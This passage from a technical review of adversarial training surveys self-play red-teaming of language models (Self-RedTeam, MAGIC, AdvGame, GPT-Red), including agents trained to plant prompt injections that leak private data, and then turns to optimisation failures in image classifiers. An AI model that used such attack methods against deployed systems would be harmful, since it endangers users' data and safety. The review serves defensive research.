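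Language models add another difficulty because the attacker can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. The defender gets no signal to fix weaknesses the attacker never finds. The game can then appear settled because the attacker has stopped finding new attacks, even though the defender is still vulnerable.

The training objective also differs from the game in the theorem because it includes rewards for following a set format and for preserving the intent of the original request. Liu and colleagues interpret these rewards as approximate constraints on the players. Under that interpretation, the guarantee holds only approximately, and only for attackers who obey the constraints.

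Their results show that the trained models were still far from the theoretical endpoint. During training, the defender came to give harmless replies almost every time. But jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection still succeeded against the trained Qwen2.5-14B model 37.2% of the time, down from 74.2% before training. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, succeeded on 66% of requests, down from 76%.

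Self-play worked better than training on a fixed set of attacks in some tests. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time against a model trained on fixed attacks, and 37.2% of the time against the same model trained with self-play. On another collection of jailbreaks, the success rate was about 10% with either method. Both versions answered about 96% to 97% of XSTest's harmless requests, so extra refusals don't explain the difference on WildJailbreak.

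### MAGIC and AdvGame

Self-RedTeam trains the same weights both to write attacks and to resist them. Two later methods, MAGIC and AdvGame, use separate models. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAGIC* that the opposing goals interfere with each other during training. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, the AdvGame paper, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) add that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is bound to be unsafe as a defender.

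MAGIC trains the attacker and defender in turn, freezing one while the other learns. Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first give the attacker worked examples. They also prove a stronger theorem based on a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give its best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker would never choose.

The difference between an ordinary equilibrium and a subgame perfect one matters when replies are random. Suppose the defender answers some prompt excellently half the time, scoring +1, and unsafely the other half, scoring −1. The average is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by sending this prompt if the game's score is already 0. An ordinary equilibrium can therefore leave the weakness in place. A subgame perfect equilibrium does not allow this weakness, because the defender would do better by always giving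 the excellent answer. Wen and colleagues say that computing such an equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, so their training only approximates it.

AdvGame updates the attacker and defender together but does not use a zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Paulus and colleagues instead reward the attacker for making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. Their judge compares two outputs and picks the better one, because language models tend to be more reliable at this than at giving numerical scores. To keep training stable, they generate the training text with a running average of each model's recent weights.

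Both groups compared their method with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B. The first four columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last is the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered, all in per cent:

| Evaluation | Defence | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | PAIR | GCG | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | None | 70.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 94.0 |
| MAGIC | Self-RedTeam | 44.2 | 23.7 | 31.9 | 22.5 | 90.4 |
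| MAGIC | MAGIC | 19.8 | 5.5 | 25.3 | 11.3 | 94.5 |
| AdvGame | None | 69.6 | 31.6 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 82.4 |
| AdvGame | Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 16.8 | 37.2 | 23.4 | 82.8 |
| AdvGame | AdvGame | 8.5 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 25.3 | 81.2 |

The WildJailbreak and HarmBench columns use fixed jailbreak prompts, while PAIR and GCG attack each model directly. Both new methods were clearly more robust than Self-RedTeam in most of these tests. The two evaluations used different judges and settings, so their results don't show which new method is better.

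MAGIC's advantage is probably smaller than it appears in the first two columns. Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard both to reward MAGIC in training and to judge the tests in those columns, whereas Self-RedTeam had trained with a different judge. A third model, GPT-4o, judged the PAIR and GCG tests, and MAGIC led Self-RedTeam by less than seven points on PAIR. MAGIC also did little to stop multi-turn attacks. X-Teaming succeeded on 85.4% of requests against MAGIC and 94.9% against the undefended model when a request counted as a success if any of ten strategies worked.

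Results on other models were less favourable. AdvGame made Llama-3.1-8B refuse many harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, lowering the share it answered from 98.8% to 69.9%. MAGIC lowered the share of harmless XSTest requests that Qwen2.5-14B answered from 93.6% to 88.8%.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from an attacker that keeps learning. When Wen and colleagues froze MAGIC's attacker after its initial training, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 12.7%, lower than the 19.8% for the full method. But the resulting model answered only 81.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 94.5% for the full method. In this test, continuing to train the attacker reduced needless refusals but did not improve measured robustness.

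In AdvGame, replacing the learning attacker with one trained only to produce correctly formatted prompts raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 16.6%. The rate rose more when the judge scored outputs one at a time (30.8%) or when the researchers stopped averaging recent weights (49.5%). The learning attacker helped, but much of AdvGame's robustness depended on the quality of the judging and the stability of the training.

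### Attackers that repeat themselves

A trained attacker earns reward for any attack that works, so once it has found one, training does little to make it find others. This can lead to mode collapse, in which the attacker repeats a narrow set of attacks. The defender then gets plenty of practice against those attacks and almost none against the rest.

When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, a single tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks, even though the attacker started from many different requests. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. A defender that learns to stop a frequently used attack removes the reward for it, which pushes the attacker to find another.

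But a changing defender isn't always enough. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained both an attacker and a defender with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each output against others produced for the same task. The attacker still tended to settle into a narrow range of attacks, and two recent techniques for preventing this didn't solve the problem. The researchers warn that this narrowing may limit the defender's robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

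### GPT-Red

OpenAI tried to avoid mode collapse by training an attacker against many defenders. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the result, a model that looks mainly for prompt injections. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run anyone has documented. Each round of self-play works as follows:

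1. The system picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and one of the defenders. It also picks an attack goal, such as leaking private data, and a place in the task where an outsider could plausibly plant material.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by altering something a real outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
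4. The defender carries on with its task with the final attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths made it worthwhile for the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues checked this with an early version of the attacker trained against nine frozen defenders. Attacks that worked on one defender often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adapt to its target instead of relying on a single universal attack.

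Smaller experiments tested whether a learning attacker produces a better defender. The researchers trained one defender with self-play and others against attackers that never learned, including one that could test and revise its attacks. On evaluations not used in training, the self-play defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Later versions of the attacker were also generally better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so both players were making real progress rather than cycling like the players in the $xy$ game.

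OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. Models since GPT-5.2 had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so the company was in effect updating its defences with each release. The main results for GPT-5.6 were:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Fixed attacks written by people for that competition | None succeeded |
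| Attacks, datasets and a whole task area kept out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| A difficult class of direct attacks by GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%; GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% |

The third row is the most informative about unfamiliar attacks. For one of its tests, the researchers sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs, from this training. GPT-5.6 became much more robust on these tests during training, but between 11% and nearly half of the attacks still succeeded. Some of the apparent failures may come from ambiguous tasks or grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score.

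The figure of less than 4% is an average over attempts, so an attacker who can keep trying might do better. But the test excluded the additional safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products, so it overstates how often attacks would succeed in practice. Wallace and colleagues say they tested for excessive refusals but give no figures. They describe robustness as "far from solved", and say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks.

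### Exposure before a fix

Relying on updates leaves users exposed until the fix arrives. The second condition of adversarial resilience addresses this by requiring some protection from the start. Regularised training can provide such protection. Its penalty raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under StAdv from 2.1% to 48.2% before the network had trained on that attack. A three-and-a-half-hour update, with rehearsal of l2 noise, then raised it to 65.1%.

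But an attacker who can choose among unfamiliar attacks needs only one that works. Dai and colleagues also tested networks trained on l2 noise against a union of twelve attack types. The penalty raised union accuracy from 0.1% to 5.9%, so such an attacker would still have succeeded almost every time. The update times also exclude noticing the attack, reproducing it, and testing and releasing the new model, which could take much longer than the training.

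The value of updating a defence quickly depends on the harm. When a social media filter misses some posts, the damage grows the longer the gap lasts, so a quick repair prevents most of it. But if a prompt injection leaks someone's private data, no later update can undo that. In such cases, finding attacks before release matters more than recovering quickly afterwards, and finding them early is the main advantage of training against an attacker that learns.

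### Shared blind spots

A trained attacker can prepare the defender only for attacks it can find. The risk of missed attacks is most concerning when the attacker and defender are closely related. In Self-RedTeam they are the same model, and GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, an earlier model in the family it was meant to protect. GPT-Red also supplied many of the attacks used to test GPT-5.6. If it consistently misses one kind of attack, that kind will be missing from both the training and much of the testing, and GPT-5.6 will look safer than it is.

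In AdvGame, for example, Paulus and colleagues deliberately limited their attacker to readable language. PAIR, which also writes readable prompts, succeeded on only 7.2% of requests against the resulting Qwen defender. GCG, whose strings are usually unreadable, succeeded on 25.3%, slightly more than against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues suggest adding a separate filter for unreadable text, which would cover this gap because they already know about it.

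For GPT-Red, the human-written competition attacks are a more independent check, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. But people wrote those attacks in 2025 for older models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red found successful attacks in more of the competition's scenarios than people did, although Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still discover kinds of attack that it would miss. A harder test would let skilled people, and attackers built from unrelated models, work on GPT-5.6 directly and adapt as they went.

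## Whether adversarial training settles in poor local optima

Maini and colleagues blamed "suboptimal local minima" for the uneven robustness of earlier networks trained against multiple attacks. A local optimum is a solution that no small change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere. Researchers often use the term more loosely, for several failures with different causes and remedies.

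### Four failures

| Failure | What goes wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck attack | The training attack stops at a weak perturbation, so it solves the inner problem badly | More steps, more restarts or a different attack finds a much higher loss on the same network |
| Stuck weights | The loss on attacked training images stays high, although other weights for the same network would lower it | Another starting point or schedule reaches a much lower loss, while small changes to the stuck weights don't help |
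| Masked gradients | The training loss is low because the network makes the training attack fail | Attacks that don't use the network's gradients do more damage than attacks that do |
| Lopsided robustness | The network resists some attack types much better than others | Accuracy under each attack type, compared with that of a better-balanced network |

When people say adversarial training settles in a poor local optimum, most mean that the weights are stuck at a local optimum of the outer problem, which is to minimize the training loss. An attack can also get stuck, but at a local optimum of the attacker's problem. A network with masked gradients may have the lowest possible training loss, which would make it a global optimum. Uneven robustness across attack types is a result that any of these could cause, as could a real conflict between the attack types.

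Accuracy on test images isn't enough to tell these failures apart, or to tell them from overfitting, in which a network resists attacks on its training images but not on new ones.

### Restarting the attack

Early evidence suggested that attacks don't usually get stuck in poor local maxima. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times on the same image, it reached maxima with similar losses. Along a straight line from one maximum to another, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

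PGD missed some damaging perturbations, though. The MNIST network scored 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, 90.4% with 20 starting points, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starting points. The CIFAR-10 network scored 50.0% against the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% against 20 steps, so the training attack missed a successful perturbation on about 4% of images, a modest shortfall.

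These tests covered l-infinity noise. The inner problem was much harder for the l1 attacks of the time, as shown by Maini and colleagues' l1-trained network, which resisted its training attack well but did very badly against a wider set of l1 attacks. Restarting a gradient attack also can't rule out masked gradients, because every restart uses the same misleading gradients.

Mądry and colleagues also studied the outer problem and found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 it dropped sharply whenever they reduced the size of the training steps. Larger networks reached a lower loss. The weights therefore improved for most of training, but the final loss may not be the lowest the network could reach.

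### How attack strength changes the landscape

In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) asked whether stronger attacks make good weights harder to find. Their simplest example has one input, $x=1$, one weight $\theta$, and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$, which falls as $\theta$ becomes more negative. The attacker can move the input by up to $\varepsilon$. The worst input is $1+\varepsilon$ when $\theta$ is positive and $1-\varepsilon$ when it is negative. The worst-case loss therefore has a kink at $\theta=0$, where its slope jumps from $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ to $(1+\varepsilon)/2$.

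With $\varepsilon=0.6$, the slopes on the two sides are 0.2 and 0.8. Both are positive, so training correctly keeps pushing $\theta$ below zero. With $\varepsilon=1.2$, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, so the lowest point is the kink. A model with $\theta=0$ gives the same output for every input, but no other weight does better because the attacker can now reverse the sign of the input. Training has therefore found the global optimum. Liu and colleagues similarly proved that, for linear classifiers with three or more classes, ignoring the input minimises the worst-case loss beyond some attack strength.

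For neural networks, they bounded how much the gradient of the worst-case loss $\mathcal L_\varepsilon$ can differ between two sets of weights:

$$\|\nabla \mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla \mathcal L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\|\le L_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

The constants $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ limit how fast the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. In ordinary training, $\varepsilon$ is zero, so nearby weights have nearly the same gradient. In adversarial training, a tiny change in the weights can make a distant perturbation the new worst case, and the gradient can jump by an amount that grows with $\varepsilon$. A training step based on the old gradient may then work poorly.

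Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this account. In the first 2,000 updates, stronger attacks produced smaller gradients, and the weights moved away from their starting point more slowly. In the last 2,000 updates, the gradient was almost zero without attacks, but with stronger attacks it stayed large and the weights kept moving around. Stronger attacks also led to sharper solutions, meaning that the loss rose faster as the weights moved away from them. When the researchers moved the weights slightly in either direction along the sharpest axis, the two networks had very different adversarial examples. Moving the weights in a random direction barely changed the adversarial examples.

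The large final gradients mean that the weights hadn't settled at a smooth local optimum, where the gradient would be close to zero. But the weights could still have settled at a minimum at a kink, like the one at $\theta=0$, where the slopes on either side are far from zero.

### Raising the strength gradually

The proposed remedy was to begin with a weak attack. In the linear version, the strength after $d$ of $D$ passes through the data is

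$$\varepsilon(d)=\min\!\Big(\varepsilon_{\text{target}},\;\varepsilon_{\max}\frac{d}{D}\Big).$$

On CIFAR-10 the target was 8/255 and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ was 16/255, so the strength was 4/255 a quarter of the way through and reached its target at the halfway point. The table shows error rates under a strong version of PGD, in per cent, so lower is better:

| Network | Constant strength | Strength raised gradually |
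|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 15.2 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 58.2 | 57.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 57.3 | 55.7 |
| CIFAR-10, three ResNet-18 snapshots combined | 50.3 | 49.7 |

The gains are small, and the VGG result is within the variation between runs. If ordinary networks were badly stuck early in training, a gentler start should have helped them more. In the last row, Liu and colleagues reset the learning rate twice during training and combined the predictions of three saved versions of the network, which reduced the error by about seven points even at constant strength.

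Small networks gave a much clearer result. On MNIST, with noise of up to 0.4, networks with a quarter or an eighth of the usual width failed to train when the strength of the noise was constant, but trained successfully when it rose gradually. Good weights therefore existed that the usual procedure didn't find, which makes this the best example in the early literature of weights getting stuck.

Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to dead layers. Adversarial training favours neurons that output zero, because an attacker can't influence them. If every neuron in a layer outputs zero for every image, no gradient passes back through the layer, so the earlier layers stop learning and the network gives the same answer for every image. Small changes to the weights don't fix this. Mądry and colleagues had earlier blamed a lack of capacity when their small networks gave every image the same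 label, but some of those networks may have had enough capacity and failed because of bad initial weights.

More recently, Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025), in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, studied how fast training leaves a local minimum once it is near one. They compare centralised training, in which several computers update one model, with decentralised training, in which each computer keeps its own copy and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' copies. Escape is measured by how far the average worst-case loss of the copies has risen above its value at the minimum after a given number of steps. They prove that decentralised training escapes faster when batches are large and attacks are weak, and find that disagreement between the copies helps them leave.

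The proof approximates the curvature of the loss by its value at the minimum and assumes that each image has a single worst perturbation. Decentralised training may lose its advantage under stronger attacks, and in some experiments it ended in sharper minima. It still gave better accuracy under attack with large batches, which Cao and colleagues link to the centralised method optimising the training objective less well under strong attacks. Their results suggest that training can optimise the outer problem poorly when attacks are strong and batches are large. Since the analysis starts from a local minimum, it doesn't show how often ordinary training ends in a poor one.

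### Networks that make the attack fail

In 2017 researchers described a failure that better optimisation would not fix. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, studied training on one-step attacks, which assume that the loss rises in a straight line along the gradient. They pointed out that such training has at least two very different global minima. In one, no allowed perturbation fools the network. In the other, which they call degenerate, the network still has damaging perturbations but the one-step attack doesn't find them:

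$$L(\text{one-step example})\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

The loss surface bends so sharply near each image that the gradient points in a poor direction for an attack. The training loss is low both for this network and for a robust one, so the training objective does not favor the robust network.

They found this behaviour in a version of Inception v3, a large image network, that Kurakin and others had trained on one-step attacks in earlier work on ImageNet. On 1,000 images, they compared the loss from the one-step attack with the loss from a stronger iterative one. The one-step loss was 19% of the iterative loss for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the defended one. The average cosine similarity between the directions of the two attacks was also lower for the defended network, at 0.02 instead of 0.13. The defended network's gradients were larger on average but less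 informative.

The defended network had an error rate of 26.6% on one-step attacks computed on the network itself, but 36.3% on attacks computed on a different, undefended network. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it, so this reversal is a reliable sign of masked gradients. Attacks computed on the defended network were also weaker against other networks. They gave the undefended Inception v4 an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for attacks computed on the ordinary Inception v3. Training had weakened the attack itself, instead of just teaching the network to recognise its output.

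Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer didn't intend. To counter it, they also train on attacks computed on other, fixed networks, because the network being trained can't weaken those attacks. Stronger multi-step attacks also help but require more computation.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Later work found that one-step training can suddenly switch to a degenerate solution, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. The network gains robustness for a while. Then, within a single pass through the data, its accuracy against PGD falls to around zero while its accuracy against the training attack keeps rising.

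Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, tracked how well a straight line predicts the loss during training. Their linearity error for a perturbation $\delta$ is

$$\xi=\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x)\big|.$$

Suppose the loss on an image is 0.5 and the gradient predicts that the attack will raise it to 1.5. If the loss on the attacked image is 1.4, the error is only 0.1. If it is instead 0.3, the error is 1.2, and the attack has made the image easier to classify. Li and Yu found that this error jumped at the moment of collapse but stayed negligible throughout multi-step training with TRADES.

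They then added the linearity error to the training loss as a penalty. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity noise of up to 8/255, in per cent:

| Training attack | One-step attack | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 78.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One step from a random start | 50.8 | 45.1 | 41.5 |
| One step with the linearity penalty | 55.4 | 49.6 | 44.3 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 50.1 | 43.9 | 43.4 |

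The network in the first row did best against the one-step attack but had no robustness. Training ranged from 30 to 100 passes through the data, so small differences between the other rows mean little. Still, training with a one-step attack can evidently make a network about as robust as training with PGD does, provided something stops the network from learning a curved loss surface. NCAT's good results with single-step training against several norms fit this explanation.

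### Robust overfitting

In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter described a different problem, now known as robust overfitting. Partway through multi-step adversarial training, accuracy under attack began to fall on test images while it kept rising on training images. The training loss was still falling, so the weights weren't stuck, but lowering it further made the network worse at resisting attacks on new images.

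Other findings from the period support this. Liu and colleagues cite work in which large enough networks reduced their training error under attack to almost zero, and in which extra data narrowed the gap between training and test performance. Tramèr and Boneh's multi-attack networks also labelled every attacked CIFAR-10 training image correctly. Such a network has little training loss left to remove, so its main problem can't be a poor local optimum in the usual sense. It matters more which of many low-loss solutions training reaches.

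*Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) gives an exact example of two solutions that have the same loss but differ in robustness. The task has one feature that equals the label, two that never change, and others that each appear in only one training example. Plain gradient descent and adaptive methods, which adjust the step size for each weight separately, both fit the training data perfectly. With 100 examples in each class, an l-infinity change of about 0.005 is enough to make the adaptive solution misclassify an image it would otherwise get right, while the gradient descent solution withstands changes of about 0.25. Neither method finds the best classifier, which uses only the first feature and withstands changes of up to 1.

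The example shows that a solution with low training loss can still be very fragile, and that the choice of optimiser can determine which solution a defender gets. It uses ordinary training without attacks, so it doesn't explain robust overfitting.

### What convergence theory guarantees

In some simple cases, adversarial training has no poor local optima. Khoury proved that the loss for adversarial training against l2 noise is convex in least-squares linear regression, so every local optimum is also a global one. For nearly every attack strength there is exactly one best solution, and any reasonable optimiser finds it. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks because their outputs aren't linear in their weights.

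Theorists have proved a similar guarantee for ordinary training of very wide networks. With enough hidden units, the weights have to move only slightly to fit the data. In the small region they cross, the loss is at its lowest value wherever the gradient is zero, so gradient descent has no poor local optimum to stop at.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, extended this kind of result to games between two networks. They rely on hidden convexity, where the loss is complicated as a function of the weights but simple as a function of the networks' outputs. For example, the loss $(F-1)^2$ has one valley as a function of the output $F$. If a single weight $\theta$ produces the output $F=\theta^3$, the derivative of $F$ is zero at $\theta=0$. The gradient of the loss is therefore also zero there, and training that starts at that point never moves, although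 the loss is 1. If instead $F=\theta^3+\theta$, the derivative of $F$ is never zero, so the gradient of the loss is zero only where $F=1$. Much of the proof shows that wide networks with random starting weights behave like the second case, and that training never brings them to weights where they behave like the first.

The games they cover have the form

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\; I_1(F_\theta)+I_2(F_\theta,G_\phi)-I_3(G_\phi),$$

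where $F_\theta$ and $G_\phi$ are the outputs of the two networks. The terms $I_1$ and $I_3$ are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards everywhere, and $I_2$ is linear in each player's output separately. If the players take turns to make gradient steps, they converge to an equilibrium with high probability. Taking turns matters because updating both players at once can diverge even in games with hidden convexity.

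The required width grows roughly as $n^3/d$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of inputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, which gives about 40 billion hidden units even ignoring the formula's constants. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis acknowledge that their networks are fully connected with one hidden layer, while practical networks are deep and often have convolutional layers. They also assume smooth activation functions, which excludes the widely used ReLU, and assume that an equilibrium exists.

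The game also differs from the usual adversarial training of an image classifier, where the attacker has no network and chooses a separate, limited perturbation for each image. That perturbation passes through the defender's network, so the attacker's choice and the defender's output don't combine in the simple way that $I_2$ requires. A second theorem is closer to this setting because its players choose inputs to fixed networks, but those networks have random weights, while a real attacker faces a trained network.

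Even a theorem without these gaps would apply only to the training objective, so it could rule out weights getting stuck in a poor local optimum but not robust overfitting.

### What the 2020 multi-attack results prove

On MNIST, Maini and colleagues found that training with "max" or "avg" was unreliable, since most of the step sizes they tried gave poor union accuracy. Training the same network with multi steepest descent gave better weights, so the architecture wasn't the limit. These results don't show that the worse networks were at local optima, because test accuracy doesn't tell us how the training loss behaves near their weights.

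The pointwise attack showed that masked gradients explain much of the MNIST result. The local optimum was better for Tramèr and Boneh's l2 specialist. A masked network may have a lower training loss than a robust one, in which case a better optimiser would have reduced robustness.

The "avg" strategy can also produce uneven robustness even when training succeeds. Suppose one set of weights has losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.1 under three attacks, and another has a loss of 0.6 under each. The first set has the lower average loss, 0.5 compared with 0.6, so it is better under the "avg" objective, although its worst loss is nearly twice as high. Weights like the first set could be the global optimum of that objective and still have poor union accuracy.

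This explanation doesn't apply to "max", which is meant to minimize the same worst-case loss as multi steepest descent. But Croce and Hein got a much better "max" network on CIFAR-10 by retraining it with different settings. Any of these settings could have affected overfitting or the quality of the training attack, as well as the path the weights took.

A proper test would compute the worst-case training loss of both networks with the same strong attack. If the weaker network had the higher loss, its training would resume from its current weights, with small steps and that strong attack. A quick drop in loss would show that the old training attack was the problem, while no drop would suggest that the weights were stuck in a poor local optimum. Croce and Hein's fine-tuning partly does this test. It quickly made a network trained for l-infinity robustness robust to l1 noise as well, so those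 weights weren't stuck once the training objective included l1 noise.

### Paths between solutions

Another way to study the problem is to look at what lies between two solutions. In ordinary training, researchers can usually join two separately trained networks by a curve through the space of weights along which the loss stays low, a property known as mode connectivity. Two networks joined like this aren't in isolated valleys. A common choice of curve is

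$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\theta+t^2\theta_2,$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two trained networks and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Halfway along, the weights are a quarter of each trained network plus half of $\theta$. The researcher trains $\theta$ to make the average loss along the curve as low as possible.

Liu and colleagues looked for curves of flat loss between pairs of adversarially trained networks. These were easy to find for weak attacks, but for stronger ones the loss rose in the middle of the curve. They concluded that minima are less well connected under adversarial training. This suggests that the minima lie in separate valleys, though a more flexible curve might have avoided the rise.

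Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, connected an ordinary network to an adversarially trained one by a curve through weight space. The loss on clean images stayed low along the whole curve, while the loss on attacked images had a barrier. But they trained the curve on the clean loss, so the training did not make it avoid weights that are vulnerable to attack.

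Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, used a curve to connect a network trained against l-infinity attacks to one trained against l2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Networks between the ends of the curve had low robustness when it was trained on clean images. When they trained the curve with multi steepest descent instead, some networks in the middle resisted both attacks well, although each of the two original networks was weak against the attack it wasn't trained on. The best network on the curve had an accuracy of at least 48.19% under each attack separately, compared with 45.92% for a network trained directly with multi steepest descent.

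They suspected that ordinary training gets trapped in local minima or at saddle points, where the gradient is near zero although the loss can still fall. To search more widely, their full method picks good points on a curve, restarts training from them with one attack each, and joins the resulting networks by a new curve. With two kinds of noise, restarting from two such points raised the lowest accuracy from 48.19% to 48.89%. Little further gain was possible, because even the network trained only against l-infinity noise scored just 49.03% against it.

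With three kinds of noise, the gains were larger. The l2 limit here is 1, twice the usual one, and all figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Training | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi steepest descent | 40.14 | 48.58 | 47.50 | 38.35 |
| Curves and restarts | 46.21 | 51.86 | 46.23 | 41.47 |
| Curves and restarts, with cheaper starting networks | 46.10 | 48.92 | 46.39 | 42.03 |

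The same architecture could again produce a better-balanced network, but the comparison has some weaknesses. The full method made about 400 passes through the data in total, some of them in parallel, while multi steepest descent made 200. Choosing the best of many points on a curve also tends to overstate the result. The attacks were versions of PGD, which can miss masked gradients. One baseline in the published results has a union accuracy of 21.85% but an l1 accuracy of 16.61%, which is impossible if both come from the same attacks on the same images.

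The experiment also doesn't test whether the weaker multi-attack network was at a local optimum. Its curves connect networks trained on a single attack, which nobody would expect to be optimal for several. A more direct test would measure the worst-case training loss along curves from the network trained with multi steepest descent to the better network. If the loss fell steadily along any of these curves, the first network was not at a local optimum. If every curve tested had a barrier, that would support the view of Wang and colleagues but not prove it.

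Later defences, including *Robust CurveMoE*, started from connectivity. *Deep Adversarial Defense Against Multilevel-Lp Attacks* (2024) joins an l-infinity specialist to an l1 specialist, and its main assumption is that paths between such networks can stay robust to both attacks. The success of such methods shows that good solutions lie between specialists, so the loss landscape is less likely to consist of isolated valleys at the attack strengths they use.

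### Language models

Similar failures can occur in language models when an attacker collapses onto a few tactics, because it then doesn't expose the defender's other weaknesses. R2D2's robustness was also uneven, but poor optimisation isn't needed to explain this, since it had trained against GCG and not against persuasive rewriting.

The three MixAT runs on Zephyr-7B are more puzzling. They differed only in their random seeds, so training can evidently settle on several solutions that are equally robust but answer harmless requests at very different rates. Resuming training from the least useful model, with the seed of the most useful one, would take little compute and would test whether the least useful model was stuck in a local optimum.

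## Whether the shortfall comes from the task or from the training

Suppose a network has a loss of 0.7 under both noise and rotation, and further training doesn't lower the worse of the two. The table shows two invented explanations. For simplicity, the network has one weight with five possible settings, and training can move it only one setting at a time.

| Setting | Poor training: noise | Poor training: rotation | Conflict: noise | Conflict: rotation |
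|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

In both cases training stops at setting 2, because a step either way raises the worst loss to 1.0. With poor training, a much better balance exists at setting 5, but with a conflict, no setting does well on both attacks. The first three rows are identical, so you can't tell the two cases apart by measuring near setting 2.

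Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to different attack types conflicts on an artificial task. Maini and colleagues raised union accuracy on MNIST by changing only the training attack, so at least some of the shortfall there came from training. Neither result shows how much of the shortfall on photographs comes from the task or from the training, and for photographs the network may also be too small or the training images too few.

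### Training on 21 attack types

Wang and colleagues, who developed the fine-tuning method for 21 attack types, also tried to measure the conflict directly. They took a CIFAR-10 network trained on l-infinity noise and fine-tuned it on one attack type after another, with three passes through the data for each. After each round they recorded how accuracy had changed under every attack in the set. The larger of their two matrices covers 11 attacks. The table gives part of it, with changes as fractions, so 0.01 is one percentage point:

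| Attack used in training | Change under l-infinity | Change under l2 | Total over 11 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity noise | +0.058 | +0.077 | +0.303 |
| l2 noise | −0.105 | +0.041 | +0.198 |

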